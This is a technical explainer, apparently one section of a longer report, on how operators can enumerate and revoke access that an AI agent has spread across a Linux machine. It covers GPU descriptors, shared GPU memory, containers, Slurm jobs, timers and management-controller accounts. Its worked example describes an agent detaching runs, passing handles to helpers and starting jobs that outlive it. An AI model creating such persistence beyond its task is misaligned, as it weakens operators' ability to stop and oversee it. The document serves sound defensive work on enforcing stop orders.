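An analyst can compute an upper bound on future access despite undecidability. The commands of Harrison and colleagues test only whether rights are present, so deleting a right can't make a new command possible. The analyst can ignore all deletions, let one stand-in represent everything that programs might create, and keep adding rights until no command adds another. In the matrix with 800 entries, this takes at most 800 additions. The result includes every right that could leak, along with some that never would.

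For current access, Zhu and Wang likewise accept either a full listing or a sound upper bound of whatever can carry the agent's authority, within a boundary declared in advance. Anything they can neither list nor bound counts as "indeterminate". The eight paths of the worked example would come out differently:

| Paths | What the operator can establish |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: child process and helper | An exact list of open GPU descriptors, if the operator pauses the server's processes during the scan |
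| 3: shared GPU memory | An exact list only if the GPU driver can report every program that shares the memory |
| 4, 5 and 6: container, cluster job and cloud machine | An exact list if each service recorded which requests came from the agent; otherwise an upper bound of everything created under the shared account |
| 7: copied token | No useful bound on who has a copy, but a bound on time, because the token expires after one hour |
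| 8: peer agent | Unknown, unless its operator can list or block the tasks it accepted |

Cancelling everything within an upper bound can disrupt unrelated work. If ten teams submit jobs under one account, the bound for path 5 includes all their jobs, and cancelling them all to stop one team's agent would destroy the other nine teams' work. The operator might prefer to cancel the jobs they can attribute to the agent and mark the rest as unknown.

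An unknown entry can't be changed to "no" just because nothing has happened yet. If the peer agent does nothing for a day, the operator learns that it had no request due that day, but it may still have one due the next.

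## What happens to a device handle when a process passes it on or dies?

An operator has the best chance of getting an exact list of GPU handles on a single Linux machine, because one kernel manages them all. But a list of file descriptors alone will be incomplete, because a descriptor is the outermost of three layers and a process can keep access without one.

### Descriptors, open file descriptions and devices

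A file descriptor refers to an open file description, which is an entry in the system-wide table of open files. The description stores the current position in the file and settings such as whether reads wait for data, and it leads to the device. According to the Linux man-pages, every call that opens a file creates a new description, while copying a descriptor only adds a reference to the existing one.

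Suppose the agent opened GPU 3 once and used that opening for both path 1 and path 2. A test server that the agent also started has since opened the same GPU by name.

| Process | Descriptor | Open file description | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 7 | A | GPU 3 |
| Training run (path 1) | 7 | A | GPU 3 |
| Helper (path 2) | 4 | A | GPU 3 |
| Test server | 5 | B | GPU 3 |

If the agent dies, the kernel closes the agent's descriptor, but description A remains because two other processes still refer to it. The kernel calls the driver's release routine only when the last reference to a description is gone, so the driver keeps whatever it set up when the agent opened the GPU.

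The Linux system call `kcmp` tests whether two descriptors, even in different processes, refer to the same open file description. Each opening of a device creates its own description, so a match between the agent's descriptor 7 and the helper's descriptor 4 shows that both came from the same opening. It doesn't show who sent the descriptor to whom, or when. The operator has to run the test before killing the agent, because a dead process has no descriptors to compare.

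### What a child process inherits

A Unix process usually starts another program in two steps. It calls `fork` to create a copy of itself, and the copy then calls `exec` to replace its program with a new one. The close-on-exec flag takes effect only at the second step, so a child that never calls `exec` keeps every descriptor, flagged or not.

In machine learning, a training program often forks several worker processes to load data, and each worker may keep a copy of the parent's GPU descriptor even if it never uses the GPU. The 2024 edition of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, includes a flag that stops a child process from inheriting a descriptor at `fork`, but according to the Linux man-pages, Linux does not support it.

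A process can also reach a device through a memory mapping. At the process's request, the kernel maps part of a file or device into the process's address space, and the process can then read and write it with ordinary processor instructions. GPU drivers use mappings to let programs submit work without a kernel call each time. The mapping has its own reference to the open file description, so the process can keep using the device after closing the descriptor.

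Descriptors and mappings behave differently as processes come and go:

| Event | Open descriptors | Memory mappings |
|---|---|---|
| The process forks | The child gets copies | The child gets copies, unless the program or driver has excluded that region |
| The process loads a new program | They stay open unless they have the close-on-exec flag | They disappear |
| The process closes a descriptor | That descriptor disappears | They stay |
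| The process dies | The kernel closes them | The kernel removes them |

After a fork, parent and child have separate memory, and according to the Linux man-pages, removing a mapping in one doesn't affect the other. The operator therefore can't clear a child's mapping by making the parent remove its own.

### Sending a descriptor over a local socket

In path 2, the agent attaches its GPU descriptor to a message on a local socket. The kernel adds a reference to description A and holds that reference with the message. When the helper reads the message, the kernel puts a descriptor for description A in the helper's table, usually under a different number. Kerrisk calls a descriptor "in-flight" when one process has sent it but the other has not yet accepted it.

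If the agent closes its copy of a descriptor or dies while the descriptor is in flight (sent but not yet received), the helper can still collect it later. One message can carry up to 253 descriptors. According to Kerrisk, before Linux 4.5 a process could keep an unlimited number in flight by sending each one and closing its copy. The kernel now applies a limit, but an ordinary process may still have many descriptors waiting in sockets.

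The helper never opens the device file, so the kernel never checks whether the helper's account may open it. Some security modules add their own check. UAPI Group's *Kernel Features*, a list of features Linux developers want, notes that SELinux can refuse to let a process receive a given descriptor. The receiver then gets a shortened list of descriptors and the same warning as when its buffer is too small, so it can't tell the two cases apart. A general way to filter the descriptors a socket accepts is still among the features wanted.

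Since Linux 5.6, a program with permission to debug another process can copy a descriptor directly out of that process's table. The process holding the descriptor doesn't have to cooperate, so this works like the "take" right in the take-grant model.

### Why changing permissions leaves open handles working

Linux checks permission to use a device file when a process opens it. Later reads, writes and driver commands go through the open file description, and the kernel doesn't check the file's owner, group or permission bits again. According to the Linux man-pages, a program can even create a read-only file and receive a descriptor that can write to it, because the new permissions apply only to later openings.

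If the operator removes all permissions from the GPU's device file, the test server can't open it again, but the descriptors and mappings in the table above continue to work. Removing the agent's account from the "render" group doesn't stop a running process from opening the GPU by name, because the process keeps the group memberships it already has.

Control groups, which the kernel uses to manage sets of processes together, can have their own device rules. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document, explains that an administrator sets these rules by attaching a small program to the group. The kernel runs the program when a process tries to access a device file, and passes it the device's major and minor numbers and the type of access (create, read or write). If the program returns zero, the attempt fails. The kernel's code makes this check when a process opens or creates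 a device file, not when it uses a descriptor that is already open. Open handles therefore keep working after a new rule is added, and a helper can use a GPU descriptor it has received even if its own group is not allowed to open the GPU.

Drivers and file systems can be designed to check permissions again after a file is opened. With some configurations of NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, a process may open a file successfully and then have its read refused, because the server checks each request itself. A GPU driver that did the same could block access through a handle that is already open, which ordinary Linux file permissions cannot do.

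### Why the process tree loses the agent

Each Linux process has a parent ID, which tools such as `pstree` use to show the process tree. When a parent dies, the kernel reassigns its children to init, or to a living ancestor that has registered as a "subreaper", a process that adopts orphans. This changes the child's parent ID, and the kernel has no field that keeps the original value.

The link can disappear long before the stop order. If the agent's harness starts a shell, and the shell starts the training run in the background and then exits, the training run becomes an orphan while the agent is still working. An operator who then lists the agent's descendants will not find it. A harness could register as a subreaper to keep orphans below it in the process tree, but they would get a new parent again when the harness died.

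According to the UAPI Group list, the log service on many Linux systems uses a sender's process ID to look up its control group. If a program exits immediately after writing a message, the service often can't find the group. Process IDs can also be reused, so an operator who notes one and acts on it later may reach an unrelated process. A pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one particular process, avoids that mistake.

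Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH v4 2/4] pidfd*, proposed a flag that a parent sets when it creates a child process. The parent receives a pidfd, and the kernel kills the child when the last reference to that pidfd's open file description closes. If the parent crashes, the kernel closes its descriptors and the child dies too. *[PATCH v5 0/6] pidfd* (2026) added a way for unprivileged programs to use the flag, by barring the child from gaining new privileges. A commit by Brauner adds the flag to a kernel source tree.

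The pidfd behaves like any other descriptor, so if a second process holds a copy, the child stays alive after the parent dies. The kernel sends the signal only to that child, so anything the child has started may survive. The agent in path 1 would not have used the flag, because it detached the training run so that the run would outlast a dropped connection.

### What the listing tools miss

Linux shows the state of its processes as files in a directory called `/proc`. For each process, `/proc/<pid>/fd` contains an entry for every open descriptor, and `/proc/<pid>/fdinfo` gives more detail. Two common tools, `lsof` and `fuser`, read this information. `lsof` lists open files and the processes that have them open, and `fuser` finds the processes using a given file. Both also check mappings, which are listed in `/proc/<pid>/maps`.

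An operator should run these tools as the administrator and outside any container. An ordinary account can't inspect other users' descriptors, and a container usually sees only its own processes. Even then, a program that reads only the `fd` directories will miss several kinds of access:

| Access to the GPU | In `/proc/<pid>/fd`? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| An open descriptor | Yes | |
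| A mapping whose descriptor the process has closed | No | `/proc/<pid>/maps` |
| A descriptor in a thread that has its own descriptor table | No | The thread's own directory under `/proc/<pid>/task` |
| A file registered with io_uring, a Linux interface for batches of input and output, whose descriptor the process has then closed | No | The `fdinfo` entry for the io_uring instance |
| A descriptor in an unread socket message | No | The socket's `fdinfo` entry on newer kernels, which gives only the number waiting |
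| Permission to open the GPU later | No | The device file's permissions and the control group's device rules |

The unread message is the hardest of these to resolve. The operator may learn that one descriptor is waiting in the helper's socket, but not whether it refers to a GPU or a text file. The helper could read the message and report what it received, but the operator would then have to trust the program under investigation. If the operator kills every process that has the receiving socket open, the kernel discards the message and the reference it carries.

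If the operator can't pause the processes first, repeating the scan helps find those that appeared late, but two matching scans don't prove that nothing moved between scans.

### Control groups as a boundary

In the current version of control groups, every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the group its parent is in at that moment, and its group doesn't change when the parent dies. If the operator starts the harness in a new group, its shells and the training run also belong to that group, including any orphaned processes.

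Leaving the group requires permission. A process moves when somebody writes its ID to a file belonging to the destination group. Heo specifies that an ordinary account needs write access to that file and to the corresponding file of the closest group above both the old and new locations. An agent without the second permission can arrange processes inside its own part of the hierarchy but can't move them out. An agent that runs as the administrator can move them out, so the strength of the boundary depends on how limited the agent's account is.

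The operator also has to put the agent in the group before the agent starts the training run, because moving a process does not move its existing descendants. According to the UAPI Group list, moving somebody else's process by its ID is unsafe, because the process may die and another may take its ID before the move.

For a stop order, the group offers three useful controls:

- Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` pauses every process in the group and in any groups below it. This can take some time, and the operator should wait until the `frozen` field reads 1 before scanning. Moving a process out of the frozen group lets it run again.
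- Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` sends a kill signal to all of them. Besides catching newly forked processes, this is protected against moves between groups, according to Heo, and it works on frozen processes.
- The `populated` field reads 0 once the group and the groups below it contain no live processes.

The last of these matters because a process may not exit as soon as it receives a kill signal. If it is waiting inside a driver, it may not exit until the driver returns. Closing files can also be slow, and the UAPI Group list mentions delays of minutes for unresponsive network storage. Until `populated` reads 0, the operator can't assume that the kernel has released the group's handles.

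A control group records where a process started, but not which devices it can use or who asked for it. The helper in path 2 may belong to a different group and still have the agent's GPU descriptor. An agent can also ask the system's service manager to start a program, in which case the manager chooses the program's group, as happens with many containers. Killing the agent's group leaves both the helper and the program running, even though the group's `populated` value will read 0.

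### Taking back an open handle

Ideally the operator could withdraw the helper's handle without killing the helper. Some Unix systems can do this with a call named `revoke`. Programs used to sit on a terminal line and imitate the login prompt to steal passwords. *revoke() and frevoke()* explains that, before a real login began, `revoke` disconnected every process that had the line open. On NetBSD, one of these systems, a read from the device after a revocation returns end-of-file, and closing the descriptor succeeds as usual, according to the manual quoted in *Re* (2006), a message from the Linux kernel mailing list.

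Linux developers have discussed a similar call since at least 1999, when Kirkwood (1999), in *Re*, posted a version of a patch. That exchange already covered mappings, because closing descriptors does not end a process's access if it has mapped the device into its memory. Enberg (2007), in *[RFC/PATCH] revokeat/frevoke system calls V5*, proposed two calls that would invalidate both descriptors and mappings. Using a revoked device descriptor would return an error, and accessing a revoked mapping would send the process a signal that normally ends it.

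Other developers doubted that Linux needed this. Edgar Toernig, whom *Re* quotes, couldn't see why it was better than `fuser -k`, which kills every process using a file. His objection is fair for an agent's own programs but weaker for a shared helper, because killing the helper also ends its work for everybody else. Alan (2006) pointed out that a version for devices alone would be much easier to build. The kernel would mark the device's open files as revoked, remove the mappings and notify the driver, which would then refuse further requests.

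Linux can forcibly revoke access to keyboards, mice and other input devices. A program with a descriptor for one can issue a revoke command, which makes the input driver disable the open file description behind that descriptor. Every copy of the descriptor then stops working, whichever process has it, but descriptors from separate openings of the device still work.

The login manager on many Linux systems, systemd-logind, relies on this when people share a computer. It opens the keyboard and mouse, sends descriptors to the program that runs the user's display, and keeps its own copies. When another user's session becomes active, it revokes the first user's input descriptors, and it opens the devices again when that user returns. For a graphics device, it withdraws only the right to control the screen, so the description stays open and a program can still use the GPU for computation.

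A similar broker for GPUs would suit the worked example, if the drivers supported it. It would open GPU 3 and give the agent a descriptor for description A. One revoke command would then cut off the agent, the training run and the helper without anyone having to find them, provided the driver also removed their mappings. The test server would keep its access because it opened the GPU by name, so the operator would also have to prevent programs from opening the GPU directly.

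Recent kernel work aims instead to protect the kernel when somebody unplugs a device. A program may still have a descriptor for the device, and using it can make the kernel read memory it has already freed. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Revocable* (2025) presented a mechanism to prevent this, and *[PATCH v6 1/3] revocable* extended it to replace the operations of files that are already open. *The reverting of revocable* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman accepted the patch series for Linux 7.0, but Johan Hovold objected that nothing in the kernel used it yet and that it contained serious timing bugs. Another developer, Jason Gunthorpe, argued that drivers should instead run their operations in a context where the device can't disappear. Kroah-Hartman removed the series on 6 February 2026 and asked its author, Tzung-Bi Shih, to prepare a new one.

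Even if a later version succeeds, it will help drivers handle a device that is no longer available to any program, which is of limited use to an operator who wants to cut off one program and leave the others working. The UAPI Group list has no general revoke call, planned or current.

FreeBSD's Capsicum, which treats file descriptors as capabilities, also lacks a way to revoke a descriptor after it has been passed on. In *Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors*, Oliveira (2025) asked how developers would design a descriptor that forwards requests until its creator revokes it. A reply, *Re* (2025), identified mutual distrust between the two sides as the main design problem. A program that accepts such a descriptor from an untrusted source must handle it failing at any time.

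### Closing paths 1 and 2

On an ordinary Linux server, then, the operator has to find the processes that hold the GPU and make them close it or exit. Assume that the operator started the harness in its own control group and that the helper runs as a system service in another. This order preserves the most evidence:

1. Freeze both groups and wait until each reports that it is frozen.
2. From outside any container, list every descriptor and mapping for GPU 3, including those in other groups, and check for sockets with descriptors waiting.
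3. Use `kcmp` to compare the agent's GPU descriptors with those of the other processes, and save the results.
4. Kill the agent's group and wait until `populated` reads 0.
5. Stop the helper, or unfreeze it and have it close its GPU descriptor and remove any mappings.
6. Scan again for processes that still have the GPU open.

Step 4 closes path 1 if the training run started in the agent's group. When the run exits, the kernel closes its descriptors and removes its mappings, so the operator doesn't need to find each one. If the agent started the run through the service manager, the run will appear only in the scan, and nothing in the process tree will connect it to the agent. The `kcmp` test would help only if the run had received the agent's descriptor instead of opening the GPU itself.

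Path 2 stays open until the helper closes its descriptor and removes any mapping it has made. Restarting the helper usually does both, but systemd lets a service store descriptors with the service manager and get them back after a restart, so the operator has to check that store too. If the helper has sent the descriptor to another program, step 6 should find the new holder, unless the descriptor is still in an unread message.

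## What access can persist inside accelerators and other devices?

The kernel can list the descriptors and mappings for a GPU, but the GPU and its driver hold other state that isn't in this list. In path 3, the agent shared a region of GPU memory with an inference server. The server may be able to keep using that region after the agent exits and the server closes the descriptor it received.

### What a GPU driver keeps for each program

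Programs that compute on NVIDIA GPUs use CUDA, the company's software for general computation. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes what CUDA sets up. Each process normally has its own context, which holds its GPU address space, memory allocations and streams. A stream is a queue of commands that run in order, and each stream has a channel with a buffer from which the GPU fetches the commands.

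The GPU fetches commands itself, so it can keep computing while the process that queued them is idle. Freezing the agent's control group stops the training run from queueing more work, but the GPU still carries out the work already in the queue.

When a process dies, the driver removes its context and channels and frees its ordinary allocations, which can take a while if a long computation is running. Even after this cleanup, certain counters of memory accesses keep their values until a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU, according to *PAGE404* (2026). These old values don't let anyone use the GPU, so they matter more for confidentiality than for a stop order.

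### Sharing GPU memory with another process

CUDA's newer sharing functions separate a block of GPU memory from the addresses at which programs use it. NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management* guide gives these steps:

1. The exporting process allocates a block and asks the driver for a shareable handle to it.
2. It sends the handle to the importing process.
3. The importing process gives the handle to the driver and gets its own reference to the block.
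4. The importing process maps the block into its own GPU addresses and sets the access rights there.

On a single Linux machine, the handle can be a file descriptor, which the exporter sends over a local socket. It can also be a fabric handle, which also works between machines whose GPUs are connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU network. A fabric handle is plain data, so a process can send it in any message. The recipient can use it only if both processes have access to the same IMEX channel, a device file that administrators use to control who may share memory.

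The importer keeps its access after the exporter dies. NVIDIA's CUDA 12.8 reference, also titled *Virtual Memory Management*, explains that the driver frees the memory only when every process has removed its mappings and released its handles. Liu and colleagues rely on this to give a standby process its own references to a running program's memory, so that the standby can take over if the program dies. In a test with a language model, the standby restored the earlier throughput in 355 milliseconds. Like the standby, the inference server in path 3 would keep its access to the memory if the exporter died.

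The reference lists functions that let a process unmap and release its own memory, but none that let an exporter withdraw an importer's mapping. So even a cooperative agent could not take the region back by itself.

An older interface, CUDA IPC, also uses a handle that is plain data, which a process can pass on through a file, according to NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication*. CUDA may place several small allocations in one larger block, and CUDA IPC then shares the whole block, so the inference server could reach data that the agent never meant to share.

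With CUDA IPC, a process that imports GPU memory depends on the process that exported it. *Multiprocessing package* (2016), a page in the manual for the widely used machine learning library PyTorch, tells developers to keep the sending process running until every receiver has exited. Otherwise the sender may release memory that a receiver is still using. A developer describes a similar failure in a forum post, *Failure call of cudaIpcOpenEventHandle*. One process deleted shared data too early, the other hit an illegal memory access error, and sharing between them stopped working.

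| How the agent shared the memory | How the handle travels | If the agent exits first |
|---|---|---|
| Newer functions, file descriptor | Over a local socket | The server keeps the memory until it releases it |
| Newer functions, fabric handle | In any message, including to another machine | The importer's own reference keeps the memory allocated |
| CUDA IPC | As data, within one machine | The server may fail, because the memory may disappear |

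Ordinary software sometimes has a third process hold the memory. *No-Restart Elasticity in an Adaptive Runtime System for Cloud-Native HPC* (2026) describes an earlier design in which a daemon on each GPU used CUDA IPC to hold an application's data while the application stopped and restarted. An operator who found such a daemon would see that it was using GPU memory, but not which application had filled it.

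### When programs share a GPU through a daemon

By default, different processes take turns on a GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets them run at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service*, a control daemon starts an MPS server, which owns the GPU's scheduling resources, and each process connects to the server as a client.

According to training slides from OLCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre, clients have submitted work directly to the GPU since the Volta generation, and each client has its own address space. An operator therefore can't rely on the server to check every request.

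The MPS server makes the GPU's activity harder to attribute. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that monitoring tools such as `nvidia-smi` attribute all client activity to the server process. If the training run and the inference server are both clients, the tool may list neither. The document also says `nvidia-smi` can report each client's memory use, so whether an operator can identify the clients may depend on which figure they read. In a multi-user mode, the MPS server runs as the administrator, so its account doesn't identify the user whose work is running.

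The control daemon is a better source because its `ps` command lists each client's process ID, GPU and program name. The operator can compare the process IDs with those in the agent's control group.

Under MPS, killing a client by signal while it has unfinished GPU work can corrupt or hang the other clients, and the operator may then have to restart the MPS server and everything connected to it. Writing to `cgroup.kill` is a good way to end the agent's processes on a GPU without MPS, but it sends such a signal, so it carries this risk when MPS is in use.

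NVIDIA's control command, `client terminate` in the current version, ends one client's GPU contexts without disturbing other clients. The operator has to give the process ID as the control daemon sees it. In NVIDIA's example, a program has ID 6 inside a container and ID 1024 outside, so the operator has to enter 1024. The command doesn't kill the client's process, which can still use the CPU, the network and its files, so the operator kills the process afterwards. Liu and colleagues add that work on a client's other streams may continue until the command finishes.

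### Direct memory access and passthrough

In direct memory access (DMA), a device reads or writes memory without the processor copying each piece. A driver gives the device an address and a length, and the device makes the transfer later. An IOMMU is a unit between devices and memory that translates the addresses a device uses and blocks any that the kernel hasn't allowed. It limits which memory the device can access, but not who can give the device commands.

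When a process exits, an ordinary driver stops the device's transfers before the kernel reuses the memory. Some programs bypass that driver for speed. *uGDS* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that lets a process command a solid-state drive directly and move data between the drive and a GPU. The kernel takes part only in the setup, so it has no record of individual transfers. When the process closes the device file, a small kernel driver removes the remaining memory mappings.

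If a command times out, the SSD may still write to the memory later. The library then stops accepting new commands and keeps the memory reserved until somebody resets the drive's controller from outside. But the library runs inside the process, so killing the process would probably end this protection. An IOMMU could block a late write, although Wei and colleagues tested with it disabled.

An operator can also pass a whole device through to a virtual machine, whose operating system then runs the driver. On Linux, a framework called VFIO gives the device to the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, and uses the IOMMU to confine the device to that machine's memory. On the host, `lsof` shows the hypervisor using the device, and `nvidia-smi` doesn't list a GPU passed through this way. To find the program using the GPU, the operator has to look inside the virtual machine.

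Killing an agent inside a virtual machine leaves the virtual machine in control of any device assigned to it. When the hypervisor exits, the host kernel removes the device's IOMMU mappings and tries to reset the device. Some devices can't be reset individually, and a reset doesn't erase firmware written to a device's permanent memory.

### Memory that a remote computer can read

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends this to the network. A process registers a region of its memory with the network card and gets a remote key, which it sends to a program on another computer. It also sets up a queue pair, the card's endpoint for a connection. The remote program can then read or write the region through the two network cards without using the local processor. A log of the local process's system calls would include the registration but not the later reads or writes.

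The kernel ties the queue pairs and registered regions to an open device file. When the last reference to that file closes, the kernel destroys them, and the card then rejects any request that uses the old key. The operator can therefore cut off RDMA access without first finding out who has the key.

A surviving child process can delay the cleanup. *MTRDMA* (2026) tested a system that limits how many queue pairs each user of a shared card may create. The system's daemon reclaimed a killed worker's resources in about 0.65 seconds, compared with 14 milliseconds after a normal exit. But if the worker had created a child, the worker's quota stayed in use until the child also exited. These times are for the daemon's cleanup, not the kernel's.

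GPU memory can also be open to remote access. The library by Wei and colleagues can export a GPU buffer to an RDMA card, and the export keeps its own reference to the memory. In an orderly shutdown, the program withdraws the RDMA region before it releases the GPU buffer.

### Devices that keep their own programs and accounts

Some devices keep working after a process exits because their state isn't tied to a process. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange by loading a design. The design stays on the chip after the program that loaded it exits, so a design that handles network traffic, for example, may continue to do so. The operator has to replace it with a blank or approved design. Many boards load a design from permanent memory when they start, so the operator should check that copy before relying on a power cycle.

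A baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to turn the server on and off, see its screen and install software remotely. It has its own network connection and accounts, and it runs on standby power when the server is off. A program with administrator rights on the server can often add an account to the controller through a local device file. That account remains after the operator kills the program or reinstalls the operating system.

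The agent in the worked example did not use an FPGA or a management controller. An operator whose agent had administrator rights should still list the controller's accounts and compare them with an earlier copy.

### What each remedy cuts

| Remedy | What it ends | What it leaves | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the importer release shared memory | Its use of that region | Its own permission to use the GPU | A pause, if it has to restart |
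| End one client | That process's GPU contexts | Memory that others have imported | Little, if the operator uses the MPS command where MPS is running |
| Reset the GPU | All contexts and allocations on it | Permission to open it again | Every program on the GPU has to stop |
| Remove the server's power | All work on the server, including stuck transfers | Controller accounts, designs in permanent memory, programs that start at boot, other machines | Everyone on the server loses unsaved work |

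NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits some GPUs into hardware-isolated parts, so an operator can clear the agent's part while the others keep working. This works best if the operator splits the GPU before the agent starts, because changing the split in an emergency would require first draining the work already running. Liu and colleagues note that a GPU supports at most seven parts, in a few fixed sizes, which can leave capacity unused.

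An operator can also set a GPU's compute mode to "prohibited", which makes it unavailable to new CUDA programs. This would stop the test server from returning to GPU 3 by name, but it would also block everyone else's new CUDA programs on that GPU.

### Closing path 3

The operator may not know which sharing interface the agent used. This order is suitable for either:

1. Freeze the agent's control group. Its process still exists, so the shared memory stays valid.
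2. Have the inference server load the previous model from disk and release the shared region. If it has no command for this, restart it.
3. If the agent's programs are MPS clients, end their contexts with the control command. The operator should check beforehand that this works on frozen processes.
4. Kill the agent's group and wait until `populated` reads 0.
5. Compare the GPU's memory use with what the remaining programs need.

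Step 5 can show that something still holds the region, but `nvidia-smi` doesn't show which processes share an allocation. The operator can only list the processes that might hold it, which are all those that use any GPU in the server and any others that have an exported descriptor open. If the agent used a fabric handle, the list must also include programs on other machines with access to the same channel.

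The inference server keeps its permission to use GPU 3, which didn't come from the agent. It may also have copied the new model into its own memory. Deleting that copy would undo some of the agent's work, but path 3 is closed once the server has released the shared region.

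## Why do containers and cluster jobs outlive the agent that started them?

The evaluation container in path 4 and the training job in path 5 keep running when the operator kills the agent's control group. This is because the agent only sent each request to a daemon, a background service that was already running, and the daemon arranged for the new process to start.

When an agent asks a daemon to start a container or cluster job, the kernel treats the new process as a descendant of the daemon. The process gets its account, control group and devices from the daemon's settings, and it does not depend on the agent once the daemon has accepted the request. To trace the process back to the agent, the operator needs the daemon's records.

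### Containers

On a server that uses Docker, a common container system, path 4 would run like this:

1. The agent runs the command `docker run`, which sends a request over a local socket to the Docker daemon.
2. The Docker daemon passes the request to containerd, a second daemon that manages running containers.
3. containerd starts a small supervising process, which calls a program named runc to create the container.
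4. runc exits, and the supervising process remains as the container's parent.

Docker puts the container in a control group outside the agent's. If the agent started the container in the background, the `docker run` command has already exited before the stop order. If the command is still attached, it can forward an ordinary termination signal to the container, but not a kill signal, because the kernel ends the command before it can react. Killing the agent can therefore leave a container running when an ordinary termination signal would have stopped it.

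The Docker daemon normally runs as the administrator, so any account that can write to its socket can request a container with any GPU attached. `docker inspect` shows a container's start time, command, labels and requested GPUs, but not which account or process requested it. A harness can add a label with the agent's ID to every container it requests, but an agent that can reach the socket directly can start containers without it.

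A container can also have a restart policy. If the policy is "always" and the operator kills the container's process, the daemon starts the container again. Stopping the container through Docker prevents this only until the daemon restarts, for example after a reboot. The operator should remove the container, which also deletes the policy.

### Services and timed jobs

Most Linux systems use systemd to start and supervise services. A program can use `systemd-run` to run a command as a transient service, which exists only until it finishes or the machine reboots. systemd itself creates the process and gives it a separate control group. It can also restart a service that dies, so the operator should stop the service through systemd instead of killing its process.

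The same command can create a timer, and the older tool cron also starts programs on a schedule. A timed job has no process or open descriptor between runs, so an operator who scans the server for these at six in the evening will miss a benchmark that cron will start at midnight. The operator also has to read the schedules: systemd's list of timers, the cron table of every account the agent could use, and the queue of `at`, a tool for running a command once. A reboot removes transient timers but not cron entries.

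An ordinary account can have its own copy of systemd, which usually exits when the user's last session ends. If "lingering" is enabled for the account, that copy starts at boot and keeps running without a session.

### How a job gets through Slurm

Many research clusters use a scheduler called Slurm. According to its developer, SchedMD, a central controller manages the queue, and a daemon called `slurmd` runs on each node, or computer in the cluster.

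In path 5, the agent gives a script to the `sbatch` command. SchedMD's *sbatch* explains that the command exits as soon as the controller has received the script and assigned a job ID. The job may then wait in a queue. Once the controller has allocated nodes, a process called `slurmstepd` runs the script on the main node, as SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes. The agent and even its server may be gone by then.

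Slurm copies the script but no other files, so deleting the agent's copy doesn't affect a queued job. The job would probably fail, though, if somebody deleted the training code or data that the script uses.

One submission can lead to work much later, in several ways:

| Feature | What can happen after the agent stops | Problem for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed start | The job waits in the queue until a chosen time | It has no process yet |
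| Job array | One request creates many jobs with the same parameters | Cancelling one element leaves the others |
| Dependency | The job starts when other jobs have started or ended | Cancelling an earlier job may start it |
| Requeueing | A job returns to the queue, for example after a node fails | Its recorded submission time changes |
| Repeating job | Slurm runs it again on a schedule | Removing the schedule leaves the current run going |

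Cancelling a job can start another job that depends on it. A job with an "afterany" dependency can start once the jobs it names have terminated for any reason, and an "after" dependency is explicitly satisfied by cancellation. If the agent submitted an evaluation job to follow the training job, cancelling only the training job may start the evaluation. The dependent job can also belong to a different user, who may have been waiting for the agent's results.

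Repeating jobs use `scrontab`, which a site has to enable. All runs share one job ID, and cancelling that ID also cancels future runs, according to SchedMD's *scrontab*. Some sites require an extra flag to cancel these jobs. New Mexico State University's *Recurring Jobs* notes that they appear in the ordinary queue listing, so they are easier to find than a cron entry on some server.

### Cancelling a Slurm job

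By default, `scancel` resumes any paused job steps and signals them to terminate, then waits for a period set by the site and kills whatever remains. The operator should use this default because, according to SchedMD's *scancel*, explicitly sending the kill signal to a whole job ends its active steps but doesn't cancel the job.

A cancellation can arrive while a job step is being launched. According to SchedMD, each `slurmd` checks before starting a step whether anybody has cancelled the job since the controller issued that step's credential.

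Slurm also has to know which processes belong to the job. SchedMD's *scontrol* notes that Slurm can't identify all of a job's processes when a site tracks them by process group, and a detached child is an obvious example of one it can miss. Control groups avoid this problem, but a job that asks a container daemon on its node for a container still hands work to a process outside Slurm's control group.

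The effect of a cancellation therefore depends on how far the job has got. Zhu and Wang similarly distinguish accepted tasks from executing ones. After cancelling a pending job, the operator normally only has to deal with any jobs that depend on it. A running job may have already delegated access itself, and the operator has to trace those delegations as well.

### What Slurm records about the submitter

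Slurm keeps current jobs in the controller and can store past jobs in an accounting database. The two hold different fields, which an operator reads with `scontrol` and `sacct`:

| Field | What it contains | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| User and UID | The user the job ran as | The same for every agent that shares it |
| Account | The budget to charge | The submitter names it, and users can change it later |
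| WCKey | A free label for grouping work | The submitter may be able to choose it |
| SubmitLine | The full submission command | Shows the command, not who composed it |
| WorkDir | The directory in which the job runs | Agents may share one |
| Submit | The submission time | Changes if Slurm requeues the job |
| AllocNode:Sid | The submitting node and a system ID | In `scontrol`, but not among the fields of `sacct` |

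The last field is the most useful for separating agents that share an account. Its second part, which the manual calls only a "system id", is in practice the session ID of the submitting process, a number normally shared by processes from one login or one detached program. A harness that gives each agent its own session could use this ID to match jobs to agents. But detaching a program often creates a new session, so the harness would have to record those sessions too.

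SchedMD's *sacct* lists no field for the submitting node or session. In *AllocNode:Sid in scontrol but not sacct?*, Taylor (2024) asked the Slurm mailing list whether the database keeps this information and got no reply there. Taylor had seen older posts suggesting a script that records it when each job starts or ends. Without such a script, the operator should copy AllocNode:Sid from scontrol before cancelling anything, because the controller soon discards its records of finished jobs.

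The submission time can mislead too. If the agent submits a job at two and stops at four, and the job's node fails at six, the requeued job shows a submission time two hours after the agent stopped. The `sacct` option for showing duplicate records displays the original time.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines. A user creates an object that describes the desired work, and programs called controllers try to make the cluster match it. If the agent creates a Job object, the Job controller creates a pod, which is a group of containers that run together. The scheduler picks a machine, called a node, and the kubelet, a daemon on that node, starts the containers. Deleting only the pod doesn't stop the work while the Job still needs it, because the Job controller will create another.

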